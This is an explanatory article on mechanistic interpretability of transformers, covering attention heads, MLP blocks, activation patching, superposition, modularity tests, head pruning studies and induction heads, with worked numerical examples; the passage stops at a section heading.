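# Do attention heads and MLP blocks act as modules? Specialisation and the circuits view of neural networks

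## Transformer blocks, circuits, and what counts as a module

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its numerical settings, called weights, come from training rather than from a programmer. The usual training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. Nobody assigns a job to any part of the network, but researchers often find parts of trained networks that seem to have jobs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify those parts and work out what each one computes.

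Most of this research now concerns transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer consists largely of attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks. Both have sharp boundaries in the code, so they are the obvious candidates for modules. Whether they are modules depends partly on experiments and partly on which of several meanings of "module" is used.

### One sentence through a transformer

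A competent language model continues the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. We assume here that each of the four words is one token, though a rare word like "Colosseum" may need several. A lookup table, the embedding matrix, then replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers). The vector's length, d_model, ranges from a few hundred in small models to many thousands in large ones.

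From here on, each of the four positions carries a running vector, the residual stream. Every later part of the model reads from this vector and adds its own output to it. With a normalisation step left out, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, the stream after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the embedding and each bracket holds what one layer has added. No part can overwrite the stream, although a part can cancel earlier content by adding its negative.

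Each layer has two stages. The attention layer comes first and contains several attention heads side by side. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions. At the position of "in", a head computes a weight for every token so far, with the weights adding up to one, and then adds to the stream a weighted mixture of material copied from those tokens. One head might put most of its weight on "Colosseum" and so bring information about the landmark to the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. (The equations behind the weights and the copying are the subject of the next section.)

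The MLP block comes second and works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, the activations of its neurons. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number and multiplies by another matrix to return to d_model numbers. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. At the position of "Colosseum", an MLP block might add the information that the Colosseum is in Italy. According to Barez and colleagues, heads mainly route and combine information across positions, while MLP blocks transform it and often retrieve facts.

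After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at "in" into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. If the model has learned the landmark's location, "Rome" gets the highest probability.

### Circuits and the experiments that test them

We can draw a transformer as a graph whose nodes are its blocks, meaning single attention heads and single MLP blocks. An edge connects one block to a later one if the output of the first can enter the input of the second. Since all blocks share the residual stream, almost every block has an edge to every block after it. A circuit is a small part of this graph that supposedly carries out one behaviour, such as recalling which city a landmark is in.

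Testing such a proposal means intervening in the model. The crudest intervention is ablation, which removes a block's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Ablation doesn't show which information a block handles. The activations for "The Colosseum is in", for example, encode that the text is English, that it concerns a particular building, and that it is stating a location. Removing a block that handles any one of these would harm the answer.

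Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the method in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one block's output with the saved Louvre version. The researcher measures how far this moves the logits from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats the patched run for every block of interest. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, patching a block that only registers English grammar has no effect.

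Patching Louvre activations into the Colosseum run ("noising") tests whether a block is necessary for the right answer. Patching Colosseum activations into the Louvre run ("denoising") tests whether a block is sufficient to restore the answer "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show why the two tests can give different results. Blocks A and B both feed block C, which produces the output. If C needs both A and B, noising any of the three breaks the answer, but denoising A or B alone doesn't restore it. If C needs only one of them, denoising any of the three restores the answer, but noising A alone doesn't break it, because B still supplies the signal.

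That last arrangement occurs in real models, where some "backup" heads contribute little until an experimenter ablates another head, and then replace part of its contribution. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup replaced about 70% of what was lost. Ablating an important head can therefore make it look minor. Denoising can mislead in a different way. A late block's clean output already reflects the computation of everything before it, so pasting that output in restores the answer even if earlier blocks did most of the computing.

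The sufficiency test for a whole circuit is to ablate everything else and see whether the behaviour survives. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model trained on protein sequences, set every component to zero except the proposed circuit. The necessity test ablates the circuit, or its main edges, and leaves the rest of the model running. The two tests can identify circuits of quite different sizes. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in GPT-2 and three models of three to four billion parameters. Corrupting the 20 highest-ranked edges pushed the score for preserved behaviour below 0.1 in all four models, but the circuits that could sustain the behaviour were often large and spread out. A researcher who ran only the necessity test could wrongly conclude that those 20 edges were enough to produce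 the behaviour.

### Three features in two dimensions

A further complication is that a network can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is French", and interpretability researchers usually picture it as a direction in the vector space. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so a network can fit in more features only by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

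Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the case of three features in a plane. Each feature has a direction of length one, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart. The stored vector is the sum of the active features' directions. Reading a feature back means taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction, then applying ReLU. Any two different directions have a dot product of −0.5, which is the interference. When each active feature has strength 1, the results are as follows.

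| Active features | Stored vector | Raw readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it and the feature is recovered exactly. When two are active, both are recovered at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, so no decoder could distinguish this case from an empty input.

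So the scheme is worthwhile only if features rarely occur together. Suppose each is active independently on one input in a hundred. Then only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found this trade-off in small networks trained on artificial data of this kind. When features were active all the time, the networks kept only as many as they had dimensions. As features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, arranged in regular shapes. One of these shapes was this triangle, in which each feature gets two-thirds of a dimension by the paper's measure.

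How much superposition occurs in large language models is still uncertain. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, which Shi and colleagues point out could also happen without superposition. Two features at right angles to each other, but rotated 45 degrees against the neurons, would make every neuron respond to both even though the features do not overlap. Barez and colleagues accordingly class superposition in large models as a hypothesis. If it is right, we cannot tell how many features a block handles by counting its dimensions, and a block with one visible function may have many others.

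### Three claims that share the word "modular"

People who call a transformer modular may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is regularly taken as evidence for another.

The weakest sense in which heads and blocks are modules is that the equations split into parts. The output of an attention layer is the sum of the outputs of its heads, and the residual stream is a sum over blocks. This holds for every transformer by design, including one with random weights that can do nothing useful. It makes "remove head 7" a well-defined operation but doesn't guarantee that the result will be informative.

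A stronger claim is that a part is specialised, meaning that it matters for some tasks but not others. The standard test is a double dissociation, in which removing part A harms task A but not task B, and removing part B harms task B but not task A. The first result isn't enough on its own. If removing a head harms a model's arithmetic but not its grammar, arithmetic may just be more sensitive to damage of any kind. Finding a second head with the opposite effect rules out this explanation.

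The strongest claim is that each subtask is handled by only one part, and that this part does nothing else. A head can be specialised without meeting this standard. It may have a backup, share its subtask with another head, or serve two subtasks and be irrelevant to many others.

A network can also be specialised along lines that cut across its visible parts. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) distinguish whether individual neurons are specialised from whether the computation is modular. They trained small recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and looked for a double dissociation between two that have nothing in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with tanh activation functions, ablating the neurons most associated with each task gave a dissociation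 score of 0.00. They then searched for a rotation of the axes that would separate the tasks, and ablated directions in the rotated space instead of neurons. The score rose to 0.37, and to 0.47 when they allowed more general linear changes of axes. In networks with softplus activation functions, ablating neurons gave a score of 0.59 without any change of axes.

Some of the rise is unsurprising because a more flexible search has more ways to succeed, though Saha and colleagues scored the ablations on data not used in the search. The result concerns neurons in small networks, not heads in language models. Still, it means that if researchers find no specialised blocks, the computation may have no modules, or its modules may not follow the boundaries of the blocks.

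### Lesions, pruned heads and vision circuits

The double dissociation comes from the study of brain damage. Some patients lose the ability to recognise faces but can still recognise objects, while others show the opposite pattern. Neurologists concluded that the two abilities rely on at least partly separate mechanisms. Ablation applies the same idea to neural networks with better controls, since the experimenter chooses the lesion and can undo it.

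Two studies from 2019 applied the method to attention heads. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied translation models with 48 heads in the encoder, the half that reads the source sentence. They gave each head a gate, added a penalty for every open gate, and continued training the encoder so that the gates would close on heads it didn't need. On a standard English–Russian dataset, they removed 38 of the 48 heads, and the BLEU score, which measures agreement with human translations out of 100, fell by 0.15. On film subtitles, they removed 44 heads and the score fell by 0.25.

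The most important heads had recognisable roles. Positional heads put their largest weight on the neighbouring token at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads linked words in a grammatical relation. The best head for finding a verb's object was right in 78% of cases, compared with 41% for always choosing the word at the most common distance from the verb. In each model, one head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. A model pruned to 17 heads still had all of these roles. With further pruning, some roles changed, and positional heads began to track syntax as well.

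Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without retraining them. In an English–French translation model, only 8 of the 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference when removed one at a time, and for half of those 8, removal improved the score. Most layers still worked with a single head, but reducing the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder to its best head lowered the score by more than 13.5 BLEU points. When removing heads from across the whole model, they could take out about 20% before quality visibly suffered, or 40% in BERT, a language model tested on a reasoning task. Beyond that, performance fell sharply.

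Voita and colleagues pruned 38 of 48 heads, while Michel and colleagues pruned 20%, but the two figures are compatible because the experiments differed. Voita and colleagues let the surviving heads adapt and pruned only the encoder, where heads are easiest to spare. Michel and colleagues allowed no adaptation and also pruned the attention between decoder and encoder, which tolerates pruning worst. Their experiment therefore measured how many heads the trained model was relying on, rather than how few a model can learn to manage with.

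Neither study tested for a double dissociation, since each pruning run measured one overall score. Michel and colleagues compared two datasets for each model and found that the heads that mattered most on one tended to matter most on the other, which suggests general importance at least as much as specialisation. The roles that Voita and colleagues found are better evidence of specialisation, but several heads often tracked the same grammatical relation, so "one head per subtask" does not describe these models well.

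Chris Olah and colleagues introduced the word "circuit" a year later, in research on image classifiers. They studied features such as curve detectors and the weights that connect them. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trace how the term then spread from connections between features to connections between the components of a transformer. This change made circuits much easier to look for, because researchers know a transformer's components in advance but have to discover its features.

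Uneven heads also appear outside older translation models. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how a current language model retrieves a fact from a long text and found that, within a layer, a few heads contributed substantially while many were nearly inactive. The unevenness seems to develop during training, since the equations divide the computation into the same heads from the start. Michel and colleagues repeated their pruning at successive stages in the training of a smaller translation model. After one or two passes through the data, quality fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, as if all heads counted about equally. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the original score.

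## How the transformer's equations separate into heads

This division is hard to see in the usual code for an attention layer. Each head produces a short vector, the layer joins these vectors end to end, and one large matrix multiplies the result, which appears to mix all the heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrote the calculation so that every head has its own term, and much of the later circuits research builds on that version. The paper studied language models with at most two layers, typically with 12 heads per layer and no MLP blocks.

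### Joining heads is the same as adding them

Take a layer with two heads, whose short vectors at some position are r¹ and r². Each contains d_head numbers, often 64 or 128. The large matrix W_O has one column for every number in the joined vector, so we can cut it into W_O¹, the columns that multiply r¹, and W_O², the columns that multiply r². Multiplying a matrix by a vector means scaling each column by the matching number and adding up the columns. We can add them all at once or add each half first:

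W_O [r¹, r²] = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r²

With 12 heads, there are 12 terms. Both forms give the same output, but programmers prefer the joined form because one big multiplication runs faster than many small ones.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

At position i, a head multiplies the residual stream x_j at every position j up to i by a matrix W_V, which gives a short "value" vector for each. It averages these vectors using its attention weights A_ij, then multiplies by its own share of W_O:

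output_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The attention weights depend on two more matrices. W_Q turns the stream at the attending position into a query, and W_K turns the stream at each candidate position into a key. Their dot product is the attention score:

s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

Softmax then converts the scores for position i into the attention weights. (We leave out a constant that usually divides the scores.)

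The four matrices therefore affect the head's output only through two products. The QK circuit, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what information the head copies and how it writes that information into the stream. The separate matrices have no fixed meaning, since doubling W_Q and halving W_K leaves the head's output unchanged. Both products have d_model rows and columns, but their rank is at most d_head. A head with d_head = 64 in a 768-dimensional stream can therefore copy at most 64 independent directions.

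Elhage and colleagues justify studying the two circuits separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once, recording every attention pattern, and then running it again with those patterns frozen. In an attention-only model, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, and the OV circuits fully describe that function. The QK circuits are needed only to explain the recorded patterns.

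### Two heads and two tokens

Suppose the text is "Colosseum in", the stream has two dimensions, and each head's internal vectors have one. The stream is x_1 = (1, 0) at "Colosseum" and x_2 = (0, 1) at "in". We want to know what two heads add to the stream at "in".

Head 1 has W_Q = (0, 1.1) and W_K = (1, 0). The query at "in" is 1.1, and the keys are 1 for "Colosseum" and 0 for "in". The scores are therefore 1.1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. With W_V = (2, 0), the values are 2 and 0, and their weighted average is 1.5. The head's column of W_O is (1, −1), so it adds (1.5, −1.5).

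Head 2 has W_Q = (0, 0), so all its scores are zero and it attends equally to both tokens. With W_V = (0, 4), the values are 0 and 4, which average to 2. The head's column of W_O is (1, 1), so it adds (2, 2).

In the joined form, the vector is (1.5, 2) and W_O has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The product is (3.5, 0.5), the same as the sum of the two separate outputs.

Now let the unembedding use the first coordinate as the logit for "Rome" and the second as the logit for "Paris".

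| Contribution at "in" | "Rome" | "Paris" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token "in" itself | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Head 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Head 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Head 1 produces the preference for "Rome". Removing head 2 would not change the probabilities, because it raises both logits equally and softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If we altered head 1's QK circuit so that its attention weights became 0.25 and 0.75, its output would shrink to (0.5, −0.5) but keep its direction, and the two cities would have equal logits.

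### Word pairs and skip-trigrams

The table is a small example of what Elhage and colleagues call path expansion, which writes the logits as a sum with one term for each route from input to output. The simplest model has no layers and just multiplies the current token, t_i, by the embedding matrix W_E and then the unembedding matrix W_U. Since it has no access to earlier tokens, it can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

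One attention layer adds a term for every head:

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

With 12 heads, there are 13 terms, one for the direct path and one for each head. If we ignore position, the attention scores also depend only on pairs of tokens, through W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E. Each head therefore amounts to two lookup tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

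Together the two tables describe skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which A may occur much earlier than B. The QK table gives the score for attending from B back to A, and the OV table gives how much attending to A raises the logit of C. One learned pattern was "Israel … K" followed by "nes", as in "Knesset". Many others copied earlier text. For example, "Ralph" is often one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. Some heads attended from "R" back to the whole name and predicted "alph".

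The split into two tables also causes predictable mistakes. Suppose a head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". It must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" must raise both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also raises "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights. A single head cannot represent an arbitrary relation among three tokens, although another head or an MLP block might correct some of its errors.

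### Three ways for heads to combine

A second attention layer reads from a stream that the first has already written to. With the attention patterns fixed, the expansion now has one direct path, 24 paths through a single head, and 12 × 12 = 144 paths through one head in each layer, for a total of 169 terms.

We can multiply a later block's input matrix by an earlier block's output matrix to see how strongly the earlier block's output can affect the later block. Elhage and colleagues call the product the virtual weights between the two blocks, which can be many layers apart. If the product is zero, the earlier block writes nothing that the later one reads directly.

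A head has three input matrices, so an earlier head can affect it in three ways. Query composition changes the later head's query, and therefore which keys match it. Key composition changes the key at a candidate position, so the later head can select a token by its context instead of its identity. Value composition changes the information that the later head copies.

Value composition is the simplest, because moving information twice is equivalent to moving it once. If two heads each attend to the previous token, their combination copies information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call this combination a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product A^h2 A^h1, and its OV matrix is the product W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1.

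Query and key composition do not reduce to a single head in this way, because they change attention scores, which then pass through softmax. Each second-layer head compares a query built from 13 terms (the token and 12 first-layer heads) with a key built from another 13. Its score is therefore the sum of 169 interactions, of which one compares the two tokens directly, 12 involve only query composition, 12 involve only key composition, and 144 involve both.

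Key composition makes induction heads possible, as the next section explains. It also occurs in deployed models. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, from a text about a trip to Zambia that also mentions Ivory Coast. One head attended strongly from "Ivory" to the apparently irrelevant word "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written features related to Zambia there, and the later head was responding to those features. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The later head's behaviour could not have been explained from the tokens alone, or by studying that head in isolation.

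In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues measured composition by the size of the virtual weights, minus the size expected from random matrices. They first reported that only key composition with a single first-layer head was significant. After finding a bug in their software, they published a corrected figure that showed more composition, including two second-layer heads that also relied on another first-layer head. A separate ablation suggested that the 144 virtual heads together contributed little to this model's predictions. They thought virtual heads might matter more in larger models, which have many more of them.

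### Why blocks must share the residual stream

An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the first 25 MLP blocks have written to the stream with 100 neurons per dimension, and another 100 per dimension will read from it later. Attention heads also use the stream. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the head sizes within one layer added up to d_model, so the heads of a single layer could fill the whole stream if each used separate dimensions.

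Blocks in a deep model therefore cannot all have private channels. A block that reads the directions it needs may also pick up what unrelated blocks have written there, so large virtual weights do not prove that two blocks work together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Circuit Tracing*. Many of the strongest virtual weights between features in language models made no sense until the researchers also considered how often the features were active together.

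The argument is limited because it counts neurons rather than the information they carry. If few neurons are active at once, or many carry the same information, the stream may be less crowded than the ratio of 100 suggests. Blocks may also free up space. Elhage and colleagues found some neurons whose output weights point in nearly the opposite direction to their input weights, which could erase what the neurons read. They also found that in models with a large d_model, the token embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions.

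### The same equations with random weights

None of these derivations depends on training, and a two-layer model with random weights has the same 169 paths as a trained one. The derivations are therefore not evidence that training has given any head a particular function.

Even the division between heads can be partly arbitrary. If two heads always have the same attention pattern, only the sum of their OV matrices affects the output, and there are many ways to split that sum between them. Heads can have different patterns because each has its own softmax. If the layer added the heads' scores before a shared softmax, their QK circuits would merge into one. This affects how many token relations a layer can hold, which is discussed later.

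Evidence of what training does must come from properties that random weights lack. To test for copying, Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the full OV table, W_U W_OV W_E. A positive eigenvalue corresponds, roughly, to a group of tokens that raise one another's logits when the head attends to them. Random matrices have positive and negative eigenvalues in equal measure. In the trained one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, and inspection of the tables also suggested copying. Elhage and colleagues caution that eigenvalues are an imperfect test, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits.

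The result is good evidence that training shaped these heads, but weak evidence that it gave them different functions. The eigenvalues don't show whether ten copying heads copy different tokens in different contexts or largely duplicate one another.

Later methods need the same kind of check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on trained language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a standard test, a language model describes each feature, and the score measures how well the description predicts when the feature is active. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from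 the trained models.

However, features in the later layers of the trained models depended less on single tokens, while features in the random models remained simple throughout. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that even causal analyses, which intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. To call a head specialised, an experimenter therefore has to show that removing it has a different effect from removing a head in an untrained or otherwise unspecialised model.

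### MLP blocks, normalisation and trillions of paths

The largest gap in the 2021 framework is the MLP blocks, which contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. We can't split them into paths because they are nonlinear. If one head sends a ReLU neuron an input of 1 and another sends it −1, the neuron's output is 0. Applying the ReLU to each input separately would give 1 and 0, which add up to 1. We can still divide a neuron's input among the earlier heads, and the last MLP block's effect on the logits is linear (apart from normalisation), but we can't expand paths through the neurons themselves.

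Layer normalisation, which the equations so far leave out, causes a milder problem. Before a block reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by a measure of their spread. Researchers can fold the subtraction into the weights, but the divisor depends on the whole vector, so if one head writes a larger output, the contributions of all the other heads may shrink. On a single prompt, researchers can record the divisor and treat it as a constant. Comparing paths that pass through different normalisation steps is harder.

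Baroni, Schaeffer and Khara (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed layer normalisation from every size of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. For the largest, GPT-2 XL, the prediction loss rose by only 0.03. At least for models of this kind, the simplified equations therefore leave out a step that a working model can almost do without.

The number of paths is a harder problem because it grows exponentially with depth. In a layer with 12 attention heads, a path can go through any one head or bypass them all, which gives 13 choices per layer and 13^L paths through L layers. Twelve layers give about 23 trillion paths, even without MLP blocks. The expansion also treats the attention patterns as fixed. Ablating an early head changes the queries and keys of later heads, which may then attend to different positions, so one cannot predict the effect from the removed paths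 alone.

### From heads to features

Ameisen and colleagues adapted the expansion to complete language models, including an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the MLP blocks with transcoders, networks trained to imitate the blocks' outputs using a small number of active features. For each prompt, they froze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors and added a correction for whatever the transcoders got wrong. One feature's direct influence on the input to another is then linear:

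influence of s on t = a_s × w_st

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature, and w_st sums the effects of all paths between the two features through OV circuits and the residual stream. A single backward pass through the model can compute these sums without listing the paths. This produces an attribution graph, which connects features instead of blocks.

The correction guarantees that the graph reproduces the model's output on the prompt it was built for, but not that it describes the mechanism the model uses. Without the correction, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. When the researchers disturbed a feature, the corrected replacement predicted the effects reasonably well one layer later, but its errors grew in later layers.

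Freezing attention also leaves out the QK circuits. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question, but did not show why the model had attended to that option.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by expanding the attention scores as well. Suppose the stream at the attending position is a sum of feature directions u_f with strengths a_f, and the stream at the other position is a sum of directions v_g with strengths b_g. The score then becomes

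s_ij = Σ_f Σ_g a_f b_g (u_fᵀ W_QK v_g)

plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. In the multiple-choice example, the important heads responded to features that marked an option as the correct answer.

Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph. To limit the number of paths, they identified features in the residual stream at every layer, so that each connection crossed only one attention layer. When they asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads carried the signal for a plausible statement. When they changed "yellow" to "red", another group carried the signal for a false one. The same heads distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones. Scaling the output of a single head could reverse the banana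 answer. These heads seem to have a recognisable function, though Kamath and colleagues expect heads in general to play other roles on other text.

A list of feature pairs explains a score better than it explains an attention weight, because softmax computes each weight from the scores at all positions. A token with a modest score may still get most of the attention if every other score is lower. Some scores also remain partly unexplained. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents a method that divides a head's scores among interpretable features and measures the remainder.

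Research on features also gives more direct reasons to doubt that heads are the right units. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for attention layers in which each feature could use the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. These results, which they present as preliminary, suggest that some functions are spread over several heads. Their experiments also suggest that where information moves and what information moves are linked in trained models, even though the QK and OV circuits are separate in the equations.

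A single head can also perform several functions. Luger and colleagues found one in an early layer of Haiku with three that appear unrelated. It connected the two tokens of years such as 1776, joined the pieces of long words, and attended from one line break to an earlier one, which helped the model keep track of line length. The head's activations formed a separate cluster for each function. A head can write in many directions, so this one could keep the three results separate in the residual stream, and later blocks could use each as though it came from a different head.

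## Two attention heads that continue a repeated pattern

When a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model reads another "D", the token that followed the previous "D" is a good guess for the next one. Induction heads predict that token by following the rule "B came after A before, so predict B after this A". The rule works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data. The copying heads in one-layer models instead rely on learned statistics about particular tokens.

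Researchers have studied this circuit by reading weights, by ablating heads and by proving what a transformer needs to do the task. Few other circuits have been studied in all three ways.

### A name that occurs twice

Suppose a text begins "Mr and Mrs Dursley", with the name split into three tokens ("D", "urs" and "ley"), and "D" appears again at position 40, after "Mr". The simplest circuit that predicts "urs" next has one head in an earlier layer and one in a later layer.

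The earlier head is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position before and copies that token's identity into the stream. The stream at "urs" then contains the identities of both the current token, "urs", and the previous token, "D". These lie in different directions, so a later head can read either one separately.

The later head is the induction head. It builds its query at position 40 from the current token, "D", but builds its keys from what the previous-token head wrote.

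| Position | Token | What the key represents | Matches the query "D"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Mrs | and | no |
| 4 | D | Mrs | no |
| 5 | urs | D | yes |
| 6 | ley | urs | no |
| 40 | D | Mr | no |

The head therefore attends to position 5, one place after the earlier "D". Its OV circuit copies the token there by raising the logit of "urs". If the text continues with "urs", the same steps raise the logit of "ley".

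The match has to be strong because softmax spreads attention over all positions. If the matching position scores 6 and the other 39 score 0, it gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 39), or about 91% of the attention. In a context of 8,192 tokens, the same score would get less than 5%. The attention weights still sum to 1 when nothing matches. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the heads then attended to a special token at the start of the text, from which they copied almost nothing.

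### How the weights reveal the link

The two heads are linked by key composition. With the notation of the previous section, the part of the induction head's attention score that passes through the previous-token head is

t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev W_E) t_(j−1)

where t_i is the current token and t_(j−1) is the token before the candidate position. The product in brackets is another table of token pairs. For induction, each token should match itself, so this table should have mostly positive eigenvalues. The head's OV table should too, because the head has to copy.

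Elhage and colleagues found that all the induction heads in their two-layer model passed both tests by a wide margin. They had first noticed these heads because of their strong key composition, but the test isn't circular, since strong composition could also have come with negative eigenvalues. The heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help.

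The circuit needs at least two heads but can include more. The additional first-layer head mentioned in the previous section attended to the last several tokens, which would let two of the induction heads match a longer stretch of text. In another model, described later, several heads act as previous-token heads.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research measured how much the simple description leaves out, in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The Redwood team replaced each head's attention scores in two-layer attention-only models with an idealised version. An exact "attend to the previous token" rule recovered 99% of the loss difference between keeping the previous-token head and ablating it. For the induction head, a rule that attended only to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65%. Allowing matches on two tokens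 in a row added another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

Different circuits can also produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a mechanism based on query composition. In our example, an earlier head would attend from the second "D" to the first and copy its position, 4. The induction head would then add one and attend to position 5. So we can't tell from an induction head's behaviour alone which earlier head it depends on.

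### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues could not read the weights of large models with MLP blocks in this way, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and it must raise that token's logit. They examined 34 models at successive stages of training, including small models of one to six layers, with and without MLP blocks, and larger ones with up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

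They also measured in-context learning, meaning how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. Their score is the difference between the loss at the 50th token and the loss at the 500th, where a lower loss means the model gave the correct token more probability. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average, at the later position.

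Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change caused a visible bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models showed none of this. After the change, a model was better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times in the opening of the first Harry Potter book. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

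Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head blend the key at a position with the key at the position before:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

The model learns α, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. With this modification, a head has shifted keys without needing an earlier head. One-layer models then went through the abrupt change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than before, as the induction account predicts.

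Later studies linked the change to the circuit more closely in simple settings. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced the training of a minimal model to 19 quantities, three of which together form an induction head. The growth of these three drove the drop in loss, and it went slightly faster when the researchers held the other 16 at zero.

Induction heads can develop abruptly without an abrupt cause in the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training examples that most influenced these heads were spread evenly over training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the window where the abrupt change occurred.

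Attention patterns can also form at different points in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared when induction appears with when heads begin to direct much of their attention to the first token. In models of about a billion parameters trained on the same web dataset, one transition came after 10 to 20 times as many training tokens as the other.

### Causal evidence in small models, correlations in large ones

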